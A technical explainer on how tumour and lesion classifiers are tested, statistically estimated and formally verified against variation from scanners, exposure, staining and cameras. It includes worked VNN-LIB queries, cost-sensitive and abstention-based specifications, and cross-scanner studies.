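# Testing and Verifying Tumour and Lesion Classifiers Against Variation in Medical Images

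## How a network reads a medical image and where variation enters

Tumour and lesion classifiers are programs that sort medical images into categories, such as cancer or no cancer, harmless mole or melanoma, or different types of tumour. A lesion is any patch of abnormal tissue, dangerous or not. Almost all classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from large archives of images with known diagnoses. Some hospitals rely on them routinely. Breast screening in Stockholm and Copenhagen has moved from two radiologists per mammogram to one with AI support (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*). Of the 39 lung screening centres that answered a survey question about software, 35 used some, mostly to find and measure nodules, the small spots in the lung that may be early cancers (Konrad, Nischwitz and colleagues,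 2026, *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening*).

The image a network receives depends on the patient and on the machine, exposure, settings and processing. Acquisition variation is any difference between images that comes from the equipment and its use rather than from the patient. Doctors can disregard much of this variation, but nothing in a network's construction ensures that its output is unaffected by it. In *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images*, three slide scanners produced visibly different colour, stain density and noise, and these differences generally did not interfere with pathologists' reading.

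### From pixels to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (or voxel, in a three-dimensional scan). A neural network is a long formula that turns those numbers into one value for each possible answer. It works in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice is ReLU, written σ below, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs and two outputs:

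z₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = σ(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = σ(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For a two-pixel image with brightnesses 1 and 0, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, z₃ is 4, z₄ is 1, and the outputs are y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −9. The predicted class is the one with the larger output, which here is class 1. If that is correct, the margin (the output for the correct class minus the output for a competing class) is 13. If a different exposure recorded the same scene as 0.9 and 0.2, the outputs would be 3.2 and −6.7. The predicted class would stay the same, but the margin would fall by about a quarter, to 9.9.

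Networks for medical images have many thousands of inputs, and a large share of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, and later layers combine the filter responses into larger and more abstract patterns. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, point out that this design favours nearby structure over long-range relations. Nearby structure includes grain and edge sharpness, which a change of dose or reconstruction alters.

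A final step, softmax, usually rescales the outputs so that they are positive and add up to one. The results look like probabilities but may not be calibrated. With calibrated outputs, about 80 per cent of the cases given 0.8 for cancer would turn out to have it. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations from a consortium of 73 experts, treats calibration separately from the ability to tell the classes apart.

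Many products give the doctor a single score on the product's own scale and flag every case that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial program with scores from 0 to 100 on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. Radiologists had found 115 cancers in these women at screening, and another 15 were found within the following year. At a threshold of 23, the program flagged 109 of the 130 cancers, so its sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, was 83.8 per cent. Its specificity, the share of cancer-free cases it does not flag, was 81.8 per cent, which meant about 4,100 false alarms.

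Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. On the 11,773 mammograms from a single Siemens model, raising the threshold from 23 to 37 would have missed two more cancers and avoided about 1,250 false alarms. To evaluate a score without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds and report the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. AUC is a useful summary, but it can mislead when image acquisition varies. If a new machine lowered every score by ten points, the ranking of the cases and hence the AUC would not change, but cancers that used to score 30 would fall below the threshold of 23 and be missed.

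### Whole image, place and outline

Maier-Hein and colleagues sort image tasks by what receives the label. Image classification assigns one label to the whole image. Detection marks where each lesion lies. Segmentation labels every pixel, which outlines the lesion and lets the software compute a diameter or a volume. Because these outputs differ, evaluating detection requires counting the lesions found and missed, while evaluating segmentation requires measuring overlap with an outline that an expert drew.

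Commercial tools often chain these tasks together, so a single score can hide several steps. Transpara, the mammography program that Alström and colleagues examined, gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100, then uses a proprietary table to convert the highest into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. MammoScreen, the program in *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening*, takes the four standard views of the two breasts and returns the positions of its findings and a suspicion score from 1 to 10, with 7 and above marked as highly suspicious.

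A test of one output, such as nodule detection, can miss a failure in another, such as nodule type. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, gave a commercial lung program the same 300 CT scans in several versions. Two versions differed only in the reconstruction kernel, the filter that makes a CT image softer or sharper when the scanner computes it from the raw data. Radiologists had picked out the most important nodule in each of 111 scans. The program found 97 of these nodules with the medium-soft kernel and 91 with the sharp one, a gap that chance could easily produce. When the radiologists' nodule was also the largest the program had found, the program agreed with them on its type in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel but only 11 of 62 with the sharp one. The share of the 111 scans in which the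 program reported any important nodule fell from 77.5 per cent with the medium-soft kernel to 31.5 per cent with the sharp one, probably because of the wrong labels, since only solid and part-solid nodules counted as important.

### From patient to pixels

A mammography machine sends X-rays through the compressed breast onto a detector. The operator, or more often an automatic exposure control, sets the tube voltage, which governs the energy of the X-rays, and the tube loading, which governs their quantity. The metals of the anode and filter also shape the spectrum. Detectors differ between manufacturers. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) lists amorphous selenium with 70-micrometre pixels for Hologic and Siemens, and caesium iodide with 100-micrometre pixels for GE. Each vendor's software then processes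 the raw image for human readers, and a new software version can change the result even if the hardware stays the same. The British screening programme does not routinely keep the raw images, because of storage costs. Testers who work from its archive therefore usually have only the processed images and cannot easily separate the effect of the detector from that of the software, which Hickman and colleagues were unable to do.

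Some variation remains even when the settings stay the same. Alström and colleagues exposed an artificial breast (a phantom) with an imitation tumour five times under typical clinical conditions, and the score for the tumour ranged from 33 to 56. They tested one phantom on one machine, which is too little to estimate the spread in patients. But the result shows that a comparison of two settings needs repeated exposures at each to distinguish an effect of the setting from ordinary noise.

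A CT scanner records X-ray projections from many angles and computes cross-sectional slices from them. Lower doses give noisier projections, and if the patient receives a contrast agent, the delay before scanning also affects the image. The reconstruction algorithm, kernel, slice thickness and spacing between slices are chosen after the scan. These choices act on stored raw data, so researchers can vary them without scanning the patient again. In *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques in mitigating differences in CT*, Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025) added noise to the raw data of 100 chest scans to imitate 25 and 10 per cent of the original dose, then reconstructed the original and noisier data with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel. This produced nine versions of each scan, all with the same anatomy.

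Reconstruction settings differ between centres. The survey by Konrad and colleagues drew usable answers from 71 lung screening centres in 29 countries. Slice thickness ranged from 0.625 to 1.5 millimetres, and the kernels varied widely. Four answers named filtered back-projection, the classical algorithm, while 30 named iterative methods with statistical modelling and seven named iterative methods with deep learning. With the deep learning methods, a neural network has already altered the image before the classifier receives it. Konrad and colleagues suspect that the two could amplify each other's errors, but they call this concern largely theoretical because neutral studies are lacking.

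MRI has no fixed brightness scale, unlike CT, where water is always near 0 and air near −1,000. Duenweg, Bobholz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer* that the numbers in common "weighted" MRI scans have no absolute meaning and vary between patients, tissues and vendors. They also depend on the magnet's strength, the pulse sequence and the receiving coil. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* reports median intensities above 300 in some collections and close to zero in others. Differences in calibration and preprocessing probably account for much of this gap. A single image may also have a bias field, a smooth drift in brightness from one side to another. Yang and Yang (2026), in *A bias field correction workflow based on generative adversarial network*, trace it to uneven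 coil sensitivity, an uneven magnetic field and the patient's body.

Software usually normalises MRI brightness before the network receives the image. Duenweg and colleagues compared several methods and favoured the z-score, which subtracts the mean brightness of the organ and divides by its standard deviation. It gave equivalent distributions across sites, vendors and magnets. But the z-score by definition gives every organ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so agreement on those two numbers is little evidence that the images are comparable, and no method aligned the tails of the distributions. A large dark tumour also lowers the mean used to correct the image, so normalisation can add a distortion that depends on the disease while removing a difference between machines.

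Variation in microscope slides starts before scanning. A laboratory cuts a thin section from a block of tissue, stains it, usually with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin, and scans it. To capture the whole range of staining and scanner variation, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, cut neighbouring sections from one block for each of 14 tumour types, had 30 British hospital laboratories stain them by their own routines, and scanned the returned slides on three machines, producing 1,243 images. *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* reports that a scanner focused on one depth of a thick section blurs the rest, and that networks trained on thin sections do worse on thick ones. Slide images are too large to process whole, so software divides them into tiles, computes features for each tile, and in many systems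 combines these in a weighted sum to reach one diagnosis. Researchers often save the tiles as JPEG files, and according to *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, this compression leaves artefacts that vary with the quality setting.

Skin photographs have the least controlled imaging chain, because they can be taken with any phone, sometimes by the patient. *Photography in dermatology* (Ali and Thomsen, 2026) describes how they can differ in resolution, focus, distance, angle, lighting (daylight or lamplight) and white balance, the camera's automatic correction for the colour of the light. Flash can wash out faint lesions and lighten dark skin. Colour shifts can be dangerous when they make a lesion look benign. In *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection*, the same mole was photographed with several devices, and one camera rendered it a lighter,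 more even brown, which made it look like a typical benign mole.

### Testing, estimating and proving

Testing is one of three activities that have similar names but support very different claims. It means running the network on a number of images and recording its answers. This shows which of those images the network gets wrong, but not whether it would be right on images that nobody tried.

Statistical estimation adds a rule for sampling the images, which supports a claim about images that nobody tested. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 exposure changes at random from a stated distribution, applies them to one mammogram, and the decision never changes. The true failure rate under that distribution is then below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not apply to a hospital whose exposures follow another distribution, and rare exposures may still change the decision.

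Formal verification covers every image in a defined set by analysing the network's formula. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the task as showing that every input that meets one condition produces an output that meets another. The program that attempts this, the verifier, ends with a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For their toy network, the proof takes two lines. ReLU never returns a negative number, so y₁, which equals z₃, is at least zero, and y₂, which equals −2z₃ − z₄, is at most zero. Class 2 can therefore never beat class 1, whatever the two pixels are. This makes the network useless as a classifier, but the proof is sound. Testing could not have established this result, however many images were used. A real image has too many possible versions to check one by one. If each pixel of a 224-by-224 grey image may stay the same or move one grey level up or down, the number of possible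 versions has nearly 24,000 digits. Most verification work aims at local robustness, the property that the output stays acceptable for every altered version of one given image.

"Verification" can mean either a proof or an estimate. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) uses "statistical verification" to mean estimating the probability that an input breaks the condition. The survey rates formal verification as suitable only for small networks, and gives that as the reason practitioners prefer the other two approaches. A buyer who hears that a classifier has passed "verification" should ask whether the claim covers every image in a set or only a sample from it.

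### Ordinary variation and deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack is a change to the input that someone chooses to make the network fail, usually by running a computer search against that network. Such changes are often invisible. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. Acquisition variation comes from the physics of the device, not from an attempt to make the network fail. It therefore tends to change many pixels together, and it can be large and plainly visible.

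A network that is robust to small, arbitrary pixel changes may not be robust to ordinary differences in how images are taken, and the reverse is also true. For example, a network may classify an image correctly under every change of up to two grey levels per pixel but fail when a longer exposure brightens the whole image by twenty. A network may also work well on every scanner in a region but fail on a pattern of pixel changes that no scanner would produce. The first failure is usually more pressing for a hospital because it can happen without an attacker.

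Most of the tools nevertheless came from attack research, because its basic set of allowed changes is simple to define. Every pixel may change by up to a fixed amount, which mathematicians call an L-infinity ball. This gave researchers a shared problem on which to build and compare verifiers. Ordinary image changes offered no such starting point. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes measuring robustness to every possible corruption as an ill-posed problem that lacks a formal description. Particular corruptions can be easier to handle. For *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), one team placed extra layers in front of a network for small everyday photographs. These layers generated a bias field across the picture from 16 numbers, so verifiers designed for attacks could work on those numbers instead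 of the pixels.

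## Stating which changes of diagnosis are dangerous

A specification defines a set of altered images and the outputs that are acceptable for them. Most published work requires that the diagnosis never change. This rule is easy to write down, but it gives equal weight to errors that differ greatly in seriousness. Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole may be fatal, whereas a patient whose melanoma is mistaken for another skin cancer will usually still see a surgeon.

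### Local robustness

Let x be an image, y its correct class and S(x) the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of x that the specification covers. The network computes a value fⱼ(x) for each class j. It is locally robust at x if

for every x′ in S(x) and every class j other than y: f_y(x′) > fⱼ(x′)

In other words, the margin of the correct class over each competitor stays positive throughout S(x). Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the textbook version, in which S(x) is the ball of all images within a fixed distance of x. The definition works just as well if S(x) contains the same mammogram at every exposure between two limits.

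Some researchers define robustness without reference to the correct class. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, require only that the network gives x′ the same class as x. A network that classifies a melanoma as a mole in every version of the photograph meets that requirement, so they also report verified-robust accuracy, the share of images on which the network is both correct and robust.

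The stricter definition needs a known diagnosis, so a tester can apply it to an archive but not to a new patient. It also doesn't cover images that the network already misclassifies. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam verified two small networks on DermaMNIST, a collection of magnified skin photographs reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The networks classified 69 and 71 per cent of the test images correctly, and the verifiers received only correctly classified images. Even if all of those passed, each network would still misdiagnose about 30 per cent of the unaltered test images.

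### The same property as a search for a violation

A verifier receives the property in negated form, so it searches for an image x′ in S(x) and a class j other than y such that fⱼ(x′) ≥ f_y(x′). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes this convention, in which each specification defines a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such image exists and the property is proved, while "satisfiable" means that the verifier has found a violation. If the verifier runs out of time, the result is "unknown".

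Many verifiers read these questions in a text format called VNN-LIB and load the network from a separate file. Take the two-pixel network from the worked example of Kwiatkowska and Zhang, an image with brightnesses 0.9 and 0.2, and a perturbation set in which each pixel may change by up to 0.1. After a line with the version number, the query in VNN-LIB 2.0 reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
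  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.3))

(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Numbering starts at 0, so Y[0] is the output for class 1, the correct class. Four lines describe S(x), and the last line describes the violation. The result is "unsatisfiable" because, in this range, the first output is always positive and the second never is. With more classes, the last line becomes a list of conditions joined by "or", one for each wrong class.

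It is easy to write a query that proves the wrong thing. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that people writing VNN-LIB queries must negate the property by hand. If someone forgets and asks for an image on which the correct class wins, "satisfiable" shows only that the network is right on at least one image. Contradictory pixel limits are worse, because no image meets them and the result is "unsatisfiable", which looks like a proof. A tester can catch this by removing the violation condition and rerunning the query, which should then be satisfiable, with the original image as one solution.

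Whoever writes the query must also decide whether a tie counts as a violation. If both pixels may fall to 0, the toy network scores both classes 0 on the black image. The query above counts this as a violation, although class 2 never scores higher than class 1. Counting ties as violations is cautious because software may break a tie either way.

The number type also affects what a proof covers. If the query uses "real", the verifier may treat the network as exact arithmetic, although a hospital's computer rounds every intermediate result. A query with "float32" covers the rounded calculation instead. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 could not make this distinction, and that its grammar was so loose that different verifiers adopted incompatible variants. The new version also allows two copies of one network in a query, so a specification can limit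 how far the score may differ between two versions of the same image. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 only in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, so anyone reading a certificate should check which version and number type it used.

### Leaving out the harmless changes

DermaMNIST takes its seven classes from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin images that Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) describe in *The HAM10000 dataset*. *Explainable AI-Based Skin Cancer Detection* classifies three as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads), and a joint class of actinic keratosis and intraepithelial carcinoma (rough patches that are precancerous or an early cancer). The benign classes are naevus (an ordinary mole), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions.

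Suppose that a verifier examines a melanoma and proves these lower bounds on its margin, by following the possible range of values through the layers:

| Competing class | Lower bound on the margin of melanoma |
|---|---|
| Naevus | +0.4 |
| Benign keratosis | +0.2 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | −0.1 |

Throughout S(x), the value for melanoma is at least 0.4 above the value for naevus and at least 0.2 above the value for benign keratosis, so the network cannot classify any image in S(x) as either of these benign classes. It might output "basal cell carcinoma", because the verifier proved only that the value for this class is at most 0.1 above the value for melanoma. Full local robustness is therefore unproved, but it may still hold, because a proved bound can be lower than the smallest margin over the set.

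A safety specification can accept this result. Let D(y) be the set of dangerous alternatives for the correct class y, the wrong answers that would cause serious harm. The weaker property is

for every x′ in S(x): the class with the highest value is not in D(y)

A positive margin over every class in D(y) is enough to prove it. For "never called benign", the verifier would also need positive bounds for dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. In VNN-LIB, the tester simply removes the harmless alternatives from the list. With the classes numbered alphabetically by their usual abbreviations, melanoma is number 4, and the violation becomes:

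```
(assert (or (>= Y[2] Y[4]) (>= Y[3] Y[4])
            (>= Y[5] Y[4]) (>= Y[6] Y[4])))
```

This query is slightly stricter than the property. Suppose an altered image scores 1.0 for melanoma, 1.5 for naevus and 2.0 for basal cell carcinoma. Naevus scores higher than melanoma, so the query reports a violation, but the network still diagnoses a cancer because basal cell carcinoma scores highest. An exact query must check whether a benign class scores higher than all six others, which turns each item in the list into a group of conditions joined by "and". The competition rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe allow such combinations. The simpler query is a reasonable first attempt, because a proof of it also proves the weaker property. If that proof fails, the tester can try the exact query.

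Few published results make this distinction. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam counted any change of class as a violation. Of their 640 verifier runs on skin and chest images, 145 ended in a counterexample, but the total does not separate melanomas relabelled as moles from moles relabelled as some other harmless lesion. A hospital would need that breakdown to judge the risk.

Sorting classes into benign and malignant is not always enough to define D(y). *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) states that excision is the best management for melanoma and most basal cell carcinomas, whereas actinic keratosis needs only local therapy. If a melanoma is labelled "actinic keratosis", a doctor might therefore treat only its surface and leave the tumour in place. Actinic keratosis therefore belongs in D(melanoma), even though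 it counts as malignant. Dangerous changes also need to be defined for measured outputs, because a lung nodule close to a size limit can change category with the CT kernel.

### One-sided properties for a score

For a product that gives a single score, let s(x) be the score and t the threshold. The safety property for cancers is then one-sided:

for every cancer x in the test set and every x′ in S(x): s(x′) ≥ t

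The score may rise as far as it likes, but it must not fall below the threshold.

A network that labels every image "malignant" satisfies this property, and a verifier will prove that it does. A low threshold has a similar effect. At a threshold of 0, the mammography program that Blum and colleagues tested on Swiss screening data would have flagged every cancer at any exposure, along with all 22,543 cancer-free mammograms.

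A second property closes this loophole by requiring that, for benign cases, s(x′) < t for every x′ in S(x). No real product will meet it for every benign case, since false alarms occur even on unaltered images (18 per cent in the Swiss data at a threshold of 23). The requirement therefore has to set a minimum share, for example that at least 75 per cent of benign test cases stay below the threshold in every version. This caps the false-alarm rate at 25 per cent even if every patient were imaged at the least favourable setting. The rate in practice would normally be lower, and estimating it requires a realistic distribution of settings.

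The same threshold must satisfy both properties. Suppose the verifier confines a cancer's score to between 28 and 47, and a harmless lesion's score to between 9 and 26. At a threshold of 23, the cancer passes but the harmless lesion fails. Both pass at 27, and the cancer fails at 30. A verifier that reports these ranges is more useful than one that reports only pass or fail, because the tester can see whether any threshold would satisfy both properties.

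*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reports the opposite failure, a network that calls almost everything benign. Xin, Chen and colleagues trained networks to classify HAM10000 images as benign or malignant. One training method reached an accuracy of 83.1 per cent with a sensitivity of 0.8 per cent. It missed almost every malignant lesion, and its accuracy looked respectable only because most of the lesions were benign. Overall accuracy and overall robustness can both hide this kind of failure. A report should therefore give the share of cancers that stay flagged separately from the share of benign cases that stay unflagged.

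### Putting a cost on each error

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) allows for degrees of harm, whereas a list of dangerous alternatives treats every error as either serious or irrelevant. Each entry Cⱼₖ of its cost matrix C is the harm done when an image of class j is labelled k. If every entry is 0 or 1, this reduces to the dangerous-alternative property. An image of class j counts as certified if the proved margin is at least zero for every class k with Cⱼₖ > 0.

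With graded costs, each image contributes the sum of the costs of all the errors that the verifier could not exclude. The robust cost is the average of these sums over the images whose class has at least one costly error. Suppose that calling a melanoma benign costs 10 and calling it basal cell carcinoma costs 1. If basal cell carcinoma is the only class with a negative bound, the melanoma in the example contributes 1. The robust cost is pessimistic because it counts unproved cases as failures and adds up the costs of several wrong labels, although the network can give only one at a time.

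Zhang and Evans also used the matrix in training, to concentrate on preventing the errors it penalised. They compared the resulting network with one trained for robustness in general, on handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by up to a fifth of the brightness range. The share of fours that could not be proved safe from being misread as nines was 10.1 per cent with general training and 1.0 per cent with the matrix, while the error rate on unaltered digits was 3.4 and 3.0 per cent respectively. Across all their choices of penalised errors, using the matrix cut the share of images without a proof by between 30 and 90 per cent, and the reduction was generally largest when only a few errors were penalised. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that these are toy problems, and the penalties were invented for the experiments.

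Xin and colleagues brought the idea to larger networks through randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the class with the most votes. The shares of the vote determine a certified radius, the size of change that cannot alter the result:

radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of votes for the winning class, p_B is the share for the class with the next most votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. In the cost-sensitive version, p_B is the largest share among the other classes that carry a cost.

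Suppose that σ is 0.5 and a melanoma receives 60 per cent of the votes for melanoma, 30 per cent for basal cell carcinoma and 5 per cent for naevus, with the rest spread over other classes. The certified radius against any change of label is 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524), or about 0.19. If only a change to a benign class counts as dangerous, the radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 1.645), or about 0.47, more than twice as large for the same network and votes. Real votes are only a sample, so Xin and colleagues replace the shares with cautious estimates that hold with a stated confidence.

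The gain disappears when there are only two classes, because the only alternative to "malignant" is then "benign". A theorem in the same paper implies that the two radii are equal in this case. A developer who merges seven diagnoses into two before verification can therefore no longer prove the weaker property where the stronger one fails.

In their test on skin lesions, Xin and colleagues did merge the classes, so any improvement had to come from training. They penalised a missed malignancy ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Their best network had a sensitivity of 41.3 per cent, and they certified 34.4 per cent of the cost-sensitive images (apparently the malignant ones, since this figure closely follows sensitivity for every method) at a radius of 0.5. The best method without the heavier penalty reached 25.0 and 21.1 per cent. The penalty helped considerably, but the network still missed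 more than half of the malignant lesions before any perturbation, which would rule it out for clinical use. The guarantee also covers small changes of any pattern, which do not model differences in scanners or lighting.

### Certifying a coarser label

A network's prediction may switch between two related diagnoses but stay within the same broader group. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) use this in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, which deals with programs that label every pixel. If the predicted label for a pixel in a street scene switches between "car" and "truck", older methods abstain, while theirs tries to certify "vehicle" instead.

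The method first labels a small batch of noisy copies and compares the average probabilities of the two leading classes. The closer these are, the coarser the label it tries to certify. It then draws a fresh batch for the statistical test, because using the same copies to choose the claim and to test it would invalidate the stated confidence. Since a vague label is easier to certify than a precise one, Anani and colleagues score the results by certified information gain, which gives less credit for "vehicle" than for "car". On four datasets of everyday scenes, their method abstained less and scored higher than the previous one, but they did not test it on medical images.

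Leino and Fredrikson reach a similar result through affinity sets, groups of labels the user permits the network to confuse. Their network outputs a guaranteed set of labels, or rejects the image if it cannot guarantee any permitted set. On satellite images, a network with ordinary local robustness was correct and certified for 74.9 per cent of images and rejected 20.4 per cent. When "highway" and "river" could share a set with each other and with one further class, the figures were 79.8 and 17.0 per cent. Part of this improvement arises because an answer now counts as correct if the true label is anywhere in the set.

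An affinity set can be used on a new patient because, unlike a list of dangerous alternatives, it does not depend on the correct diagnosis. A guarantee of "melanoma or basal cell carcinoma" means that the classifier's label will stay within that pair under every image change the guarantee covers, but the lesion itself may be neither.

Medical diagnoses must be grouped by treatment rather than appearance. Leino and Fredrikson grouped highways with rivers because they look alike in small images. In dermatology, the same reasoning would group melanomas with moles, which can look very similar and arise from the same type of cell. A program could then certify "pigment-cell lesion" in a large share of cases without helping the doctor, who needs to know which of the two it is.

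### Who decides which errors matter

Penalties for diagnostic errors express a judgement about harm that can affect what happens to patients. Barata and colleagues asked three dermatologists to agree on a table of rewards and penalties for each pair of true and predicted skin diagnoses. A network trained with this table detected 79.5 per cent of melanomas in a separate test set, while the network it was built on detected 61.4 per cent. The two networks had about the same average accuracy.

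But experts disagree on the right balance. In another part of the study, ten specialists each named the probability of cancer at which they would remove a lesion. Barata and colleagues applied these thresholds to 7,375 lesions from 524 high-risk patients, including 55 early-stage melanomas. With the median threshold, the program would have selected 14 of the melanomas for removal, and 13 patients would have lost more than three harmless lesions. With the lowest threshold any specialist named, it would have selected 27 melanomas, and 98 patients would have lost more than three harmless lesions. Choosing between these thresholds is a judgement about how much unnecessary surgery is acceptable for each additional melanoma found.

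A manufacturer should not decide alone which changes of diagnosis are dangerous. The doctors who treat the disease know the consequences of each wrong label, the screening service has to provide the follow-up examinations, and patients bear the consequences of both missed diagnoses and false alarms. Barata and colleagues list the absence of patients' preferences as a limitation of their study and suggest that doctors and patients draw up the tables together.

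The list of dangerous alternatives should also be fixed before anyone runs the verifier. A tester who has seen the bound of −0.1 for basal cell carcinoma may be tempted to decide that this confusion is harmless. Even if it is, a specification chosen to fit the proof gives little assurance. If the list changes afterwards, the report should give both versions and the medical reason for the change.

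### When the right answer is "cannot be read"

A radiographer who sees a blurred mammogram takes another one. A classifier without such an option has to choose between "cancer" and "no cancer" for every image, however poor. Adding "cannot be read" as a third output gives the specification a safer way out. For a score, this needs two thresholds: the program flags the case at or above t, clears it below a lower value u, and abstains in between. The property for cancers then becomes

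for every cancer x and every x′ in S(x): s(x′) ≥ u

The program may flag a cancer or abstain, but it must never clear it.

Allowing abstention reopens the loophole of the network that always answers "malignant", because a program that rejects every image never calls a cancer benign. The specification therefore needs a limit on rejections as well. This limit can be hard to meet. Leino and Fredrikson's networks rejected between 56 and 64 per cent of images in a collection of everyday photographs with 100 classes. A rejection is also safe only if it leads to a follow-up, such as a new image or a reading by a doctor. If staff treat "cannot be read" as "nothing found", rejection belongs in the list of dangerous alternatives.

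Programs reject images for different reasons. The programs of Leino and Fredrikson and of Xin and colleagues abstain when they cannot certify the answer, which may happen even with a clear image. Taking another photograph will not necessarily help then, so a doctor should read the existing one. An image-quality check rejects images that show too little, and a new photograph may solve that problem. If a separate program performs this check, the verifier must analyse it together with the classifier so that the proof covers the system the hospital uses.

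Some variation hides the lesion, and requiring an unchanged diagnosis is then wrong. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam model a change of brightness by adding the same amount to every pixel and capping values at the maximum. They used small amounts, but a large enough amount would turn every photograph into the same white rectangle. The perturbation sets of a melanoma and a mole would then share an image, which a network would have to classify as both malignant and benign to satisfy both properties. Training cannot remove this conflict, which arises whenever the perturbation sets of two patients with different diagnoses overlap.

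The tester can repair such a specification in two ways. One is to shrink S(x) until it contains only images that an expert could still read, which also makes an expert more likely to accept any counterexample as a genuine failure. The other is to keep the larger set but divide it, so that the network must avoid every dangerous alternative on the readable images and answer "cannot be read" on the rest. This second option requires a boundary between the two parts, preferably set by showing experts progressively degraded images of known lesions and recording when they can no longer make the diagnosis.

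The mistake is easiest to overlook in benign cases. If S(x) for a benign mole includes images so overexposed that nothing is visible, local robustness requires the network to classify those images as benign. A melanoma photographed with the same overexposure produces the same image, so a network that meets the specification will classify it as benign too.

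## Testing on real images from different machines

The most direct test of a specification would be to image the same patient on several machines and compare the network's outputs. Hospitals can rarely do this with X-rays, because every extra exposure adds radiation without helping the patient. Researchers therefore use four substitutes, listed here from most to least controlled.

| Design | What stays the same | What varies | What can mislead |
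|---|---|---|---|
| One raw CT scan, reconstructed twice | Patient, position, exposure | Kernel or algorithm | The test covers only the steps after the exposure |
| One glass slide, several scanners | Tissue and stain | Optics, sensor, colour processing, file compression | Focus can differ from scan to scan, even on one machine |
| One phantom, several doses or machines | The object | Dose, machine, reconstruction | One artificial object stands in for all patients |
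| Different patients, different machines | The network | Machine, patients, staff, settings | A difference between patients can look like an effect of the machine |

Reconstructing the same scan with two kernels is the most controlled of the four designs, but it measures only the effect of the kernel, not that of a lower dose or a different detector. Comparing patients across machines is the only design that can measure sensitivity in a real screening programme. But if a network misses more cancers on one machine, the cause may be a difference in the women who attend that site rather than in the images. Every design also needs repeated images taken under the same conditions as a baseline for ordinary noise, as in the phantom test by Alström and colleagues.

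### One CT scan, two kernels

Soliman's June 2026 preprint, *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, used CT scans from a large American lung screening trial. Each raw scan had a soft and a sharp reconstruction. Soliman ran a freely available nodule detector on the two reconstructions and matched 155 nodules that it found in both.

The measured diameter changed by 0.27 millimetres on average, in either direction. This is a small change, but the Fleischner guidelines, which many radiologists use to plan follow-up, have cut-offs at 6 and 8 millimetres. Eight of the 155 nodules (5.2 per cent) crossed one of them, so the kernel alone could have changed the recommendation. In a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, 12 per cent of nodules of 6 to 10 millimetres changed category, compared with 5.9 per cent of those between 3 and 6 millimetres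 and none above 10. Here, Soliman counted a crossing only if the diameter had shifted by more than 0.41 millimetres, the variation expected between repeat scans.

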